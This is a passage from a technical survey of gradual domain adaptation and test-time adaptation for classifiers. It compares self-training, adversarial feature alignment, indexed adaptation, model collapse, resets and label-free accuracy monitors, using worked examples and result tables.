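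The theorem has further requirements when samples are finite. With 100 features, 20 steps and $L = 11\sigma$, it guarantees an error of at most 24% given about three million unlabelled examples per domain. The theorem matters mainly because it shows that knowing how the data can change may stop errors from accumulating at all.

In practice, one network alters the images to raise the classifier's loss, with a penalty for large alterations, while the classifier trains to lower that loss. On Rotated MNIST with steps of 15 degrees, the method beat plain gradual self-training by 8 points in the last domain. The altering network uses a module for geometric transformations, including rotation, so it can produce the same kind of drift as the benchmark. The gain would probably be smaller for a developer who does not know what kind of change to expect.

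### Buying a few true labels

A developer may be able to pay for some labels along the chain. Shi and Liu roughly estimated the possible benefit by giving plain training the true labels for all the intermediate domains of Rotated MNIST. Target accuracy rose from 90.1% to 98.4%, or about one point per 5,000 labels, since there were 42,000 intermediate images. This was only 1.3 points higher than their best adversarial run, or one point per 33,000 labels.

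A few well-chosen labels could be worth much more than this average. At the second step of the one-dimensional example with a drift of 1.5, class A lies between 3 and 4, entirely on the wrong side of the boundary, and class B lies between 6 and 7. One true label from each group would fix every mistake if the learner applied each label to its whole group.

Studies of *active learning*, in which an algorithm chooses the examples to label, have mostly examined adaptation in one step. *Discriminative Active Learning for Domain Adaptation* (2020) found that labeling 5% or 10% of the target data gave higher accuracy when the algorithm chose the examples than when they were picked at random. At 15% there was no clear difference, probably because a random sample of that size already includes most of the informative examples.

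*Active Domain Adaptation via Clustering Uncertainty-weighted Embeddings* (2020) notes that after training on the source, some classes match across domains better than others. Labels should therefore be most useful in the classes that match poorly. *Online Continual Adaptation with Active Self-Training* (2021) combines label queries with self-training for data that change over time. In a chain of domains, early labels are likely to be more useful than late ones because they improve the pseudo-labels in every later domain.

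One advantage of labeling random examples rather than deliberately chosen ones is a fair estimate of accuracy. If a model is right on 90 of 100 random examples, its true accuracy is probably within about six points of 90%. Deliberately chosen examples tend to be difficult, so accuracy on them would be misleadingly low.

### Confident mistakes and missing classes

All these methods work best when wrong labels are a minority and lie near the decision boundary, where confidence is low. A shift can break this pattern. *Improving Self-Training Under Distribution Shifts via Anchored Confidence with Theoretical Guarantees* attributes the failures of self-training under shift to a growing gap between confidence and accuracy. *Calibrated Adaptive Teacher for Domain Adaptive Intelligent Fault Diagnosis* (2023) likewise argues that poorly calibrated confidence lets wrong labels through and allows errors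 to accumulate.

The one-dimensional example shows how badly a filter can then perform. At the second step, the boundary is still at 2, so the model labels everything B and half of the labels are wrong. The 10% filter removes the class-A points between 3 and 3.2, but 44% of the remaining labels are still wrong. Keeping only the most confident half removes every wrong label, but it also removes all of class A, so a model trained on the remaining points learns nothing about where class A is.

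The other methods do not solve this problem either. Relabelling in batches gives the same wrong labels, because the boundary has not moved. Adversarial training with a small radius cannot detect that class A is missing when every example is labelled B. The robust method could have prevented the failure only if its assumptions had held at the first step, when half of class A crossed the boundary.

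Filtering can also unbalance the classes, even when most labels are right. Suppose a domain has 500 examples each of an easy and a hard class, and the filter keeps the most confident half overall. If 400 of those are easy, the hard class falls from 50% of the data to 20%. The retrained model may then be even less confident about the hard class, so the next filter removes more of it. Kumar and colleagues assume constant class proportions in their theory, but filtering can change them even if the drift does not.

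Setting a separate threshold for each class reduces the imbalance. The fault-diagnosis paper describes thresholds that adjust to the difficulty of each class, so that examples from low-confidence classes can enter training early. In the example, keeping the most confident half of each class would restore the balance, but it would also let in 150 hard examples that the overall filter had rejected as too uncertain. The thresholds also depend on predicted classes, so once the model stops predicting a class, that class's threshold has no examples to accept.

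## Matching features along the drift instead of passing labels

Gradual self-training spreads mistakes because each model learns from the previous model's predictions. Basic feature alignment uses no pseudo-labels. Its classifier learns only from the true source labels, and an encoder adapts to each domain along the drift so that every domain's feature vectors resemble the source's. One classifier can then work for all the domains if the vectors match class by class, which nobody can check without target labels.

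### The adversarial game

The most common way to match the vectors is to train two networks against each other. Wulfmeier, Bewley and Posner (2017), in *Incremental Adversarial Domain Adaptation for Continually Changing Environments*, use this procedure:

1. Train an encoder and a classifier on the labelled source data, then freeze both.
2. Copy the encoder for use on the new domain, and train a discriminator to tell the source vectors from the copy's vectors.
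3. Train the copy so that the discriminator takes its vectors for source vectors, and keep alternating between steps 2 and 3.

When the discriminator can do no better than guess, it can't detect a difference between the distributions of the two sets of vectors. For the next domain, the copy continues training from its current state, but its vectors are still compared with the source vectors. A bad match can therefore carry over, because the next match starts from it.

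### Early work on changing scenes

Following a drift by alignment predates the adversarial version. *Continuous Manifold Based Adaptation for Evolving Visual Domains* (Hoffman, Darrell and Saenko, 2014) describes the current images by a *subspace*, a small set of directions in feature space that captures most of their variation. The method updates the subspace slightly with each new unlabelled image, then realigns it with the source subspace.

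One test used a traffic camera that took a picture every three minutes. The first 50 pictures had labels saying whether any cars were at the intersection or approaching it. On pictures from the next five days, adaptation raised average precision from 80.4% to 84.3% with a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier. In a second test, the labelled vehicles were cars and trucks built in 1950–1954, and the later ones were built up to 2000. With features from a deep network, accuracy rose from 85.9% to 89.7%, but with a nearest-neighbour classifier on the same features it fell from 84.6% to about 82%, so the benefit depended on the classifier.

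Wulfmeier and colleagues applied the adversarial version to driving. Their network, which marks the drivable part of a street image, had labels only for morning images and adapted through midday, afternoon and evening to night. Mean average precision at night was 76.3% without adaptation, 78.7% after direct alignment with the night images, and 80.2% after alignment in steps. Alignment with all the later images pooled together gave 78.8%, so the order mattered more than the extra data. The differences are small, and the paper doesn't report variation between runs. The last step, from evening to night, was also abrupt because the street lights had come on.

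In a test on digits squeezed to 30% of their height, accuracy levelled off at 10 to 20 intermediate domains and did not fall noticeably with more. In experiments with gradual self-training, however, error rose again when there were too many intermediate domains. This difference is consistent with how the methods work, since an extra alignment step does not retrain the classifier on another set of predicted labels.

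Repeated alignment is prone to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses accuracy on earlier domains as it adapts to later ones. In *Adapting to Continuously Shifting Domains*, Bobu, Tzeng and colleagues (2018) aligned upright digits with seven rotated domains in turn, from 45 to 315 degrees. The final model was 96.0% accurate at 315 degrees but only 15.1% accurate at 45. To reduce forgetting, they used *replay*, which stores a few examples from each domain with the model's scores for them and penalises later models for giving different scores. With replay, accuracy was 84.4% at 45 degrees and 96.5% at 315. The paper gives an average of 90.4% over all eight angles, but the eight figures in its table average 87.2%.

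Replay helps if old conditions return, as daylight does. It also brings back some label passing, because the stored scores are the model's own predictions and may be wrong.

### Predicting an index instead of a category

A discriminator that sorts patients into age groups treats all groups as equally different. Mistaking a 50-year-old for a 60-year-old costs it no less than mistaking the same patient for a 90-year-old. Wang, He and Katabi (2020), in *Continuously Indexed Domain Adaptation*, instead have the discriminator predict a number $u$, the *domain index*, such as an age or an angle. They train on the whole range at once, so there is no chain of steps along which a failure could spread. With an encoder $\phi$, a classifier $h$, a discriminator $c$ and a weight $\beta$, the objective is

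$$\min_{\phi,\,h}\ \max_{c}\ \ \mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\big[\ell(h(\phi(x,u)), y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}\big[(c(\phi(x,u)) - u)^2\big].$$

The first term is the classification loss on the labelled source examples. It stops the encoder from sending every input to the same vector, which would match all the domains perfectly but make the classes indistinguishable. The second term uses the discriminator's squared error on all the data, which the discriminator is trained to reduce and the encoder to increase. An error of one year counts as 1 and an error of 30 years as 900, so the encoder increases this term most by hiding large differences in age.

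For a fixed encoder, the best discriminator outputs the average index of all examples that share a feature vector. The encoder reaches its optimum when this average is the same for every vector, which is a weaker condition than full alignment. Suppose the index is age, there are equal numbers of patients aged 40, 60 and 80, and the encoder gives the 60-year-olds one vector and everyone else another. The average age is 60 for both vectors, so the encoder is at its optimum even though the 60-year-olds can be identified exactly from their vector.

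A *probabilistic* version closes this gap by having the discriminator predict a mean $m$ and a variance $v$, with the loss

$$\frac{(m - u)^2}{2v} + \frac{1}{2}\log v.$$

In the example, the variance of age is 0 for one vector and 400 for the other, so that encoder is no longer optimal. At the new optimum, the index has the same mean and variance for every vector, although its distribution may still differ in shape between vectors.

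Wang, He and Katabi also prove that, if the index is independent of the label, the best encoder keeps all the information about the label. The proof uses an encoder that outputs the probability of each label, and it requires these probabilities to have the same distribution in every domain. This fails if the images are sharp at some angles and blurred at others, because the labels of blurred images are less certain and the probabilities therefore depend on the angle. The proof also treats the classification loss as a measure of label information in every domain, but in training only the source examples have labels.

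The table gives accuracy in per cent. The sleep task is to recognise sleep stages from 30 seconds of breathing signal, with age as the index.

| Task | No adaptation | Stepwise alignment with replay | Index, mean only | Index, mean and variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, from 0–45° to 45–360° | 48.1 | 61.5 | 85.7 | 87.1 |
| Sleep, from ages 44–52 to 52–90 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 79.8 | 80.6 |
| Sleep, from younger and older patients to ages 52–75 | 82.4 | 82.4 | 82.2 | 83.7 |
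| Sleep, from a study of ages 72–90 to one of ages 44–90 | 75.6 | 75.3 | 75.9 | 80.1 |

The large gain on digits comes partly from the network's design. The encoder receives the angle and contains a module that can rotate the image, so it could simply learn to turn each digit upright. The stepwise method scored far lower here than in the paper that introduced it, possibly because the digits appear at every angle instead of eight fixed ones, or because the network is different.

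The gains on sleep data are smaller but more relevant to real use. Using ten indices in addition to age, including heart rate and health scores, raised accuracy on the second task to 82.6%. The paper doesn't report how much any of these results varied between runs.

### A sliding window

*SWAT* (Sliding Window Adversarial Training; Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) again uses a chain of domains and combines alignment with self-training. Its window covers two neighbouring domains. As in dynamic weighting, training gradually shifts the weight from the loss on the left domain to the loss on the right one, and the window then slides forward by one domain. Each loss has three parts. The first is adversarial and trains one network to move source features into the domain and another to move the domain's features back. The second is a cycle penalty like CycleGAN's. The third trains the classifier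 on the moved source features with their true labels and on the domain's own features with pseudo-labels.

The paper reran gradual self-training and GOAT with the same encoder and classifier. The figures are percentage accuracy on the target domain, using the best number of steps within each window.

| Method and given intermediate domains | Rotated MNIST, 45° | Color-Shift MNIST | Portraits | Cover Type |
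|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAT, none | 88.1 | 98.8 | 85.3 | 75.0 |
| SWAT, one | 96.1 | 99.5 | 84.8 | 74.3 |
| SWAT, four | 96.7 | 99.6 | 87.4 | 73.7 |
| GOAT, four | 85.8 | 95.7 | 83.1 | 69.3 |
| Gradual self-training, four | 75.6 | 74.0 | 80.9 | 73.1 |

On every dataset, SWAT with no intermediate domains was more accurate than gradual self-training with four. Adding one intermediate domain gave SWAT nearly all of its further gain on Rotated MNIST, while on Cover Type it was most accurate with none. Much of SWAT's advantage therefore doesn't come from the intermediate domains. It may come from the true source labels, which SWAT uses in every domain.

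There is little evidence for the gradual schedule itself. The paper compares it with constant weights on Rotated MNIST, but the two figures, 88.1% and 84.1%, are the same ones that *Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation* reports for its own schedule. They can hardly count as separate evidence for both methods.

On CIFAR-100-C, a dataset of damaged photographs in 100 classes, SWAT had a mean error of 24.8%, compared with 28.9% for the best test-time adaptation method. SWAT first trained on milder versions of the same damage, while the test-time methods adapted as the images arrived.

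The extra networks also require more time and memory. In one comparison on Rotated MNIST, SWAT took about five minutes and 4.5 gigabytes, while gradual self-training took one minute and 1.9 gigabytes.

### Matched features, mismatched classes

In the line example from Zhao and colleagues, the features match perfectly while the classes are reversed. Intermediate domains can prevent this when the classes form separate clusters. In the square example from Johansson and colleagues, each block in the halfway sample is near its old position. An encoder that changes only slightly at each step will keep the block's features where they were, so the block will keep its class.

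An encoder that receives the index also needs this restriction. Otherwise it could treat 46 degrees quite differently from 45 and swap two equally common classes at that point without changing the objective. A network that varies smoothly with the index would have to make the swap gradually, moving features through the empty space between the clusters, where the discriminator would detect them.

In the line example, intermediate domains make the result worse. If the inputs slide steadily from $[-1, 0]$ to $[1, 2]$, an encoder that follows them can match every domain to the source by subtracting the distance moved. In the target domain, this puts class 1 in the lower half of the features, where the source has class 0, so the source classifier is wrong on every target point. Direct alignment could have found the mirrored map, which was right. The example has no clusters to follow, and its class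 proportions change along the way.

Changing class proportions are a problem even when the classes are easy to separate. Suppose class 1 makes up 50% of the source and 80% of the target. If the features match perfectly, any classifier predicts class 1 equally often in both domains. A classifier that is perfect on the source predicts it 50% of the time, so it must be wrong on at least 30% of the target. Predicting class 1 more often only moves some of the error to the source, and the two error rates always add up to at least 30%.

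Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound of this kind. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) stresses that the bound holds for any algorithm, and that better alignment raises the joint error when the label distributions differ. *Robust Domain Adaptation* (2020) also describes a trade-off between invariance and how well one classifier can do on both domains.

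Intermediate domains do not solve this problem. If the share of class 1 rises by 5 percentage points in each of six steps, a classifier that is perfect on the source will still have a target error of 30% when the features are perfectly aligned with the source. Gradual self-training does not have this limit. If the clusters stay well apart, its boundary can stay in the gap between them whatever their sizes, although the 2020 theorem assumes fixed class proportions.

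The sleep experiments probably involve this problem, since older people tend to spend less of the night in deep sleep. Full alignment would make the classifier predict deep sleep equally often at every age. The gains in these experiments suggest that partial alignment can still help.

Zhao and colleagues recommend aligning the label distribution as well. If source examples of class 1 made up 80% of the weight during alignment, the features could match without forcing any errors. But the developer would have to estimate that share without target labels, and a model that has lost accuracy may estimate it badly.

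### Storage, order and unseen domains

Gradual self-training can discard the source data after training the first model and each unlabelled dataset after using it, but alignment has to keep a record of the source features. Wulfmeier and colleagues replaced this record with a small network that generates similar features, which lowered precision at night from 80.2% to 79.4%. Replay also stores examples from every past domain. SWAT keeps the source data, and the indexed method trains on all the domains together.

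Stepwise alignment, SWAT and gradual self-training need only the order of the domains. The indexed method needs a number for every example, including each new input after deployment, and that number must reflect how the data change. Age may track the changes in breathing signals, but the date captures little of the change in images from a camera that records at both noon and midnight every day.

In exchange, an indexed encoder can accept index values outside the range it trained on. The published "extrapolation" results do not test this, because the encoder had unlabelled data from the older patients. The earlier one-dimensional example, with class A on [0, 1], class B on [3, 4] and a drift of 0.8 per step, shows how this could help or hurt. Suppose training data end at step 5. If the drift continues, an encoder that has learned to subtract 0.8 for each step is still right at step 7, while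 a self-trained model with its boundary fixed at 6 mislabels 60% of class A. If the drift stops at step 5, the self-trained model is still right at step 7, but the encoder subtracts 1.6 too much and mislabels 60% of class B.

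## Adapting to a live stream, and noticing when it goes wrong

Most of the methods described so far work on a whole domain at a time and have a known target. In deployment, inputs often arrive in small batches that need immediate predictions, and nobody knows how later inputs will drift. Privacy rules or storage limits may also make the source data unavailable. Under these constraints, test-time adaptation updates the model slightly with each batch.

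### One update

1. The model predicts labels for the current batch.
2. The algorithm computes a loss from those predictions, without true labels.
3. It changes some of the weights by a small step that lowers the loss.
4. The changed model goes on to the next batch.

Tent, a widely used method, takes as its loss the *entropy* of the predictions,

$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c,$$

which is zero when the model is certain and largest when all classes seem equally likely. It changes only the scale and shift settings of the batch normalisation layers. Recomputing those layers' averages for each batch helps even without any training. On CIFAR-10-C, it cut the error from 43.5% to 20.4% in the experiments of *Introducing Intermediate Domains for Effective Self-Training during Test-Time*.

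With two classes, predicted probability $p$ and log-odds $s$, lowering the entropy pushes $s$ away from zero with a gradient of magnitude $|s|\,p(1-p)$. This magnitude is about 0.05 at 55% confidence, peaks at 0.22 near 82%, and falls back to 0.05 at 99%. Uncertain predictions therefore have much less influence than under cross-entropy with hard pseudo-labels, where the magnitude at 55% is 0.45. But every prediction still moves further toward the class it already favors, whether or not that class is correct.

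Other methods use two copies of the model. The *student* learns by gradient steps to match the predictions of the *teacher*, whose weights $\theta^{\text{teacher}}$ are a slow average of the student's:

$$\theta^{\text{teacher}}_n = \beta\,\theta^{\text{teacher}}_{n-1} + (1-\beta)\,\theta^{\text{student}}_n.$$

$\beta$ is usually 0.999. CoTTA, which brought this design to test-time adaptation, gives the teacher altered versions of each image so that the teacher's soft labels differ from the student's predictions.

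### What gradual drift provides

If each batch differs little from the last, the model starts each update with mostly correct predictions. *Introducing Intermediate Domains for Effective Self-Training during Test-Time* measured the benefit on two streams of images from ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes with 15 kinds of artificial damage. The damage jumped from one kind to the next at full strength in the first stream, while in the second each kind built up through five levels and faded again. CoTTA's error at full strength was 62.7% with jumps and 43.1% with gradual changes.

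Tent improved less on ImageNet-C, where its error fell from 62.6% to 58.9%, and on CIFAR-100-C its error rose from 60.9% to 75.9%. The gradual stream goes through nine stages for each kind of damage instead of one, so it gives the model more data to learn from but also more updates that can go wrong.

Even recomputed averages can fail when a batch mixes different conditions. Suppose a feature measures brightness, and its value is 100 for road and 120 for pedestrians at noon, but 20 for road and 40 for pedestrians at night. In a batch from either time with equal numbers of both, subtracting the batch average puts pedestrians at +10 and road at −10. In a batch that mixes the two times equally, the average is 70. Road at noon is then at +30 and pedestrians at night are at −30, so the feature separates noon from night instead of pedestrians from road. A batch containing only pedestrians from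 one time also causes trouble, because subtracting the average puts them at zero instead of +10.

Sudden changes are a particular problem for a slow teacher. With $\beta = 0.999$, it averages roughly the last thousand versions of the student, so when a storm begins, the teacher still reflects the earlier dry weather.

### Creating intermediate domains during deployment

When the stream changes abruptly, an algorithm can create a domain between the source and the current batch. *Introducing Intermediate Domains for Effective Self-Training during Test-Time* proposes GTTA, which does this using stored source images and their true labels. One version blends each source image with the test image whose predicted class probabilities are most similar, weighting the source two thirds and the test image one third. The other transfers the test image's style by shifting and scaling each channel of the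 source image's features to match the test image's mean and spread, then decoding the result into an image. The model trains on these images with the source labels, then self-trains on the test batch.

Blending suits damage that adds something to an image, such as noise, snow or fog. Style transfer worked better on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions of familiar objects. Style transfer's error there was 53.8% with one update per batch, compared with 56.4% for blending and 57.4% for CoTTA.

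The paper also includes a test of GTTA on simulated driving, where the model labels every pixel with an object class. The score is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the area they cover together, averaged over classes and given as a percentage.

| Method | Day to night | Clear to fog | Clear to rain | Repeated cycles of light and weather | City to highway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
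| Source model | 58.4 | 52.8 | 71.8 | 46.6 | 28.7 |
| CoTTA | 61.4 | 56.8 | 70.7 | 46.4 | 33.8 |
| Self-training alone | 63.2 | 54.1 | 74.4 | 50.3 | 33.2 |
| Restyled source images alone | 66.0 | 62.2 | 74.6 | 59.1 | 41.9 |
| Both (GTTA) | 66.7 | 61.6 | 74.7 | 60.3 | 44.8 |

Most of the gain comes from the restyled images, which have true labels. These drives change gradually, but self-training alone took only partial advantage of that. CoTTA did no better than the source model on the repeated cycles, which the paper attributes to CoTTA's teacher model lagging behind.

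GTTA needs the source data. *Dance Across Shifts* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with 2,000 synthetic images, two for each ImageNet class, generated before deployment. For each test batch, the method restyles a sample of these images in two stages. The first splits a synthetic image into frequencies and replaces their strengths, which carry much of the contrast and texture, with those of a test image, but keeps their phases, which determine where edges lie. The second matches the mean and spread of early features, much as GTTA does. The model then learns from the synthetic images' known labels and from a teacher's predictions on the real test images. A further loss pulls together the features of real and synthetic images that share a label, using pseudo-labels for the real ones.

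On ImageNet-C, the average error fell from 60.3% for the source model to 44.1%. The error barely changed, to 44.6%, when Zhu and colleagues shuffled all 15 kinds of damage together. On the shuffled stream, the best earlier method they cite had an error of 50.7%, and methods that rely on continuity over time, such as CoTTA, got much worse. Restyling works on individual images, so neighbouring images in a batch don't need to come from the same domain.

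The synthetic images vary less in pose and appearance than real ones, and the generator tends to produce standard views of some animals. Restyling an image leaves its shapes where they are, so it could not produce a rotated digit. The main test runs through the 15 kinds of damage only once, which is too short to rule out a slow decline.

### Collapse

A model can reach zero entropy by giving every input the same label with complete confidence. Suppose a positive score means class B, a negative score means class A, and every example scores 1 unit from zero on its correct side, which gives 73% confidence. Suppose also that adaptation can only add the same shift $b$ to every score.

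In a batch with 60% class B, more examples push $b$ up than down. At $b = 0.5$, class B examples score 1.5 and push harder than they did at $b = 0$, while class A examples score −0.5 and push more weakly, so the net upward push has more than doubled. Once $b$ passes 1, the model labels every example B, and further updates only make its predictions more confident.

If the scores start at 3 instead, which is 95% confidence, the same batch moves $b$ only to about 0.35, where the pushes balance. This balance is stable because, above 82% confidence, the push weakens as confidence grows. Small steps therefore protect this model to the extent that they keep its predictions both correct and confident.

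Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) define collapse more broadly in *RDumb*, as accuracy falling below that of the unadapted source model. They built streams of 7.5 million ImageNet images, ten times as long as the usual test. Each image has two kinds of damage, and one fades as the other grows over the stream. The mixture keeps the source model's accuracy near 34%, 17% or 2% throughout each stream. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent.

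| Method | Usual test | Long, easy | Long, medium | Long, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Recomputed batch averages only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

ETA minimises entropy but skips uncertain images and images whose predictions resemble earlier ones. EATA adds a penalty for moving away from the original weights. ETA did very well on the usual test, but its accuracy fell almost to chance on two of the longer streams even though the damage there changed smoothly, so gradual change does not by itself keep an adapting model stable. Recomputing the batch averages never caused a collapse, presumably because mistakes don't carry over from one batch to the next.

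RDumb is ETA with the weights reset to their original values every 1,000 updates. This loses little accuracy because ETA reaches its best accuracy after about 200 updates. The exact interval hardly matters, since intervals from 500 to 2,000 updates all gave accuracies between 46.0% and 46.7% on a separate set of corruptions. Among the earlier adaptation methods in the table that train weights, only EATA avoided collapse, but it did collapse with a different network, a vision transformer. With that network, it scored 38.5% on the medium stream, against 42.0% for the source model and 50.2% for RDumb.

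### Frozen teachers, and the price of an anchor

Three years later, collapse remains common. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, show that a slowly averaged teacher only delays it. After $n$ updates, the original weights' share in the teacher is $\beta^n$. With $\beta = 0.999$, that share is 37% after 1,000 updates and below 1% after 5,000. By then the teacher is almost entirely an average of past students, and it passes their mistakes on to the next student.

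Their remedy is to set $\beta = 1$, so that the teacher permanently remains the source model, and to take predictions from the student. They tested this on four image collections, each repeated 20 times, and on the long streams of Press and colleagues. The table gives the average percentage accuracy over all five. AdaContrast is a teacher–student method that also makes the features of altered copies of the same image more similar.

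| Method | Batches of 64 | Batches of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 36.4 | 36.4 |
| Tent | 17.4 | 14.5 |
| CoTTA | 42.7 | 16.9 |
| CoTTA, frozen teacher | 45.1 | 42.1 |
| AdaContrast | 38.2 | 26.0 |
| AdaContrast, frozen teacher | 50.4 | 48.8 |
| EATA | 50.5 | 47.6 |
| RDumb | 53.3 | 46.2 |

Periodic resets still gave the best average with batches of 64, but AdaContrast with a frozen teacher came first with batches of 10. Freezing the teacher can also hurt: on the repeated ImageNet-C stream with batches of 64, it lowered CoTTA's accuracy from 52.8% to 35.4%. However, the benefit of a moving teacher can be temporary. With $\beta = 0.9999$, CoTTA beat the frozen version over 20 repetitions but fell well below it over 100. Freezing doesn't always prevent collapse, either. With a learning rate ten times the default, one frozen-teacher method scored 4.1% on ImageNet-C, compared with 18.0%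 for the source model.

Resets and frozen teachers both rely on the source model remaining useful, and these benchmarks favour that assumption. The streams used by Press and colleagues hold the source model's accuracy constant, and most of the streams used by Sójka and colleagues keep returning to the same conditions. When the data drifts steadily away from the source, the methods that prevent collapse also limit how far the model can adapt. On the rotated digits, for example, the source model mislabelled most of the target, so a reset at 60 degrees would bring those mistakes back, and a frozen teacher would keep supplying them.

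### Estimating accuracy without labels

Collapse can happen without any visible error, so a developer needs an estimate of accuracy. The simplest is average confidence, which matches accuracy if the model is well calibrated. But entropy minimisation raises confidence by design, so this estimate can approach 100% while the model collapses.

Another estimate of the model's error uses transport cost. Suppose the training data contained equal numbers of classes A and B, and the model now labels 30% of its inputs A and 70% B. If moving a unit of mass from one class to the other costs 1, the transport cost between the predicted proportions and the original ones is 0.2. At least 20% of the labels are then wrong, provided the true proportions have not changed. For a model that labels everything B, the transport cost is 0.5, so this estimate detects the collapse that average confidence misses. It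 fails if class B has become more common, and it does not detect errors that cancel out, such as when 10% of the inputs are wrongly labeled A and another 10% are wrongly labeled B.

Every estimator needs an assumption about the shift. If two classes, such as cats and dogs, swapped labels while the inputs stayed the same, a model's accuracy could fall from 90% to 10%. Any estimator would give the same answer before and after the swap, so it would be wrong by at least 40 points in one of the two cases. A complete swap is extreme, but the training labels cannot rule it out where the stream no longer overlaps the source data.

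### An alarm for a changing model

In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) designed an alarm for a fixed model whose true labels arrive after its predictions. The alarm goes off when a lower bound on the average error so far exceeds an upper bound on the source error by more than a chosen tolerance. The lower bound comes from a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that all contain their true values at once with a stated probability. With ordinary 95% intervals, checking after every batch would increase the chance of a false alarm.

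Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, extend the method to models that change and streams without labels. Their monitor flags every prediction whose uncertainty, one minus the highest class probability, is above a threshold. For the error rate, their bound comes down to

$$\text{average error} \geq \text{share flagged} - c_0,$$

where $c_0$ is the share of source examples that the original model gets right but the monitor flags anyway. If $c_0$ is 4% and the monitor has flagged 30% of the stream, the error is at least 26%, before an allowance for sampling.

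The true error equals the share of predictions flagged, minus the share flagged but correct, plus the share wrong but unflagged. The bound therefore holds exactly when the share flagged but correct is at most $c_0$ plus the share wrong but unflagged. Fog that lowered a model's confidence but not its accuracy would break this condition. Schirmer and colleagues found that the condition nearly always held for adapting models in their tests, but checking it requires labels.

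The threshold has to change along with the model, because Tent lowers the model's uncertainty and would push it below any fixed value. After each update, the monitor resets the threshold using 1,000 labelled source examples, so the developer must keep at least that many.

In the experiments, the alarm went off within 25 steps under the strongest noise on ImageNet, with similar results on yearbook portraits from later years. It stayed silent on undamaged ImageNet images and on satellite images whose error rose but remained within the tolerance. It also detected a collapse caused deliberately by running Tent with a very high learning rate until the model predicted a single class. This is probably because a collapsed model gets nearly all the stored examples wrong, so the best threshold flags everything. For methods that adapt only the last layer, uncertainty worked poorly, and the distance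 to the nearest class centre gave tighter bounds.

The guarantee limits the probability of a false alarm, to 20% in these experiments, but doesn't limit the probability of missing a failure. Detection can also be slow because the monitor tracks the average error since the start. Suppose the source error is 10% and the tolerance is 5 points. If a two-class model runs at 10% error for 1,000 batches and then its error jumps to 50%, the rate for random guessing, the average passes 15% only after another 143 batches. If the jump comes after 10,000 batches, it takes more than 1,400. A monitor that restarted periodically would react faster, but each restart would add another chance of a false alarm.

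### When input distance misleads

The distance between old and new inputs is an unreliable basis for an alarm, though it seems simpler, because a large shift may not affect the model's accuracy and a small one can ruin it. Suppose a factory camera measures equal numbers of short parts (9.9 cm) and long parts (10.1 cm), and a model sorts them with a boundary at 10 cm. The camera also records brightness on a scale of 0 to 100, which the model ignores. The alarm goes off when the Wasserstein distance from the original inputs exceeds 5.

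First the lamp ages and brightness drops from 80 to 60. This moves every input by 20 and sets off the alarm, but the model still sorts every part correctly. After the factory replaces the lamp, the camera's bracket slips, which adds 0.2 cm to every measurement. A distance of 0.2 is too small to set off the alarm, but short parts now measure 10.1 cm, so the model classifies them as long and its accuracy falls to 50%.

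Rescaling the features would help only if someone knew in advance which ones mattered. Average confidence would not reveal the slipped bracket either, because the short parts now look exactly like the old long ones and the long parts lie even further from the boundary. The proportions do reveal it, because the model labels every part long. The transport estimate therefore puts the error at at least 50%, which is correct if the factory still makes as many short parts as long ones.

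### Resetting, falling back and requesting labels

To allow a reset, the developer stores a copy of the weights before adaptation starts. A complete reset also restores the teacher and any running averages in the normalisation layers. Otherwise a corrupted teacher would soon train the restored student to repeat the same mistakes.

Partial resets seem less reliable. CoTTA restores a random 0.1% of its weights at every update, so each weight returns to its original value about once per 1,000 updates, as in RDumb. CoTTA still collapsed on the long streams, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

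A reset repairs damage from adaptation but not from the drift itself. Running the adapted model on stored source examples helps tell the two apart. If the model gives nearly all of them the same label, it has collapsed and a reset makes sense. A modest loss of accuracy on them is harder to interpret, because a model that has followed a real drift may no longer suit the old data.

When drift is steady, a recent checkpoint can be a much better fallback than the source model. In the earlier example, the classes start on [0, 1] and [3, 4] and drift by 0.8 per step, so at step 5 they occupy [4, 5] and [7, 8]. The source boundary at 2 puts everything in one class, while the checkpoint from step 4, with its boundary at 5.2, labels every point correctly. But a recent checkpoint may already contain the fault, so it is worth checking it on a few labelled examples before saving it as a fallback.

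An alarm can also trigger a request for labels. Ashrafee and colleagues use a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to compare a fixed network's uncertainty on old and new examples of a class. Suppose uncertainty exceeded 0.3 on 20% of 200 old examples and now exceeds it on 50% of 200 new ones. The gap is at least 0.30, well above the threshold of about 0.14 for significance at the 5% level, so their method requests labels and refreshes its stored examples of that class. Some requests will be unnecessary, because uncertainty can change without accuracy falling.

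To decide whether to keep an adapted model or go back to the old one, the developer needs labels only for the inputs on which the two disagree. Suppose they disagree on 80 of 1,000 inputs in a two-class task, so exactly one of them is right on each of the 80. If the adapted model is right on 60 and the old one on 20, the adapted model is 4 points more accurate on the 1,000 inputs. Both models could still be wrong on many of the 920 inputs where they agree, so the developer must also label a random sample of those to find out whether either model is accurate enough to keep running.

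## What the evidence shows on benchmarks and real drift

Researchers can test adaptation methods on datasets whose later domains have labels, using those labels only for scoring. In these tests, a chain of intermediate domains usually raises accuracy. The size of the gain is harder to establish, because the methods in many published comparisons use different data or even perform different tasks.

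### Gradual against one-step adaptation

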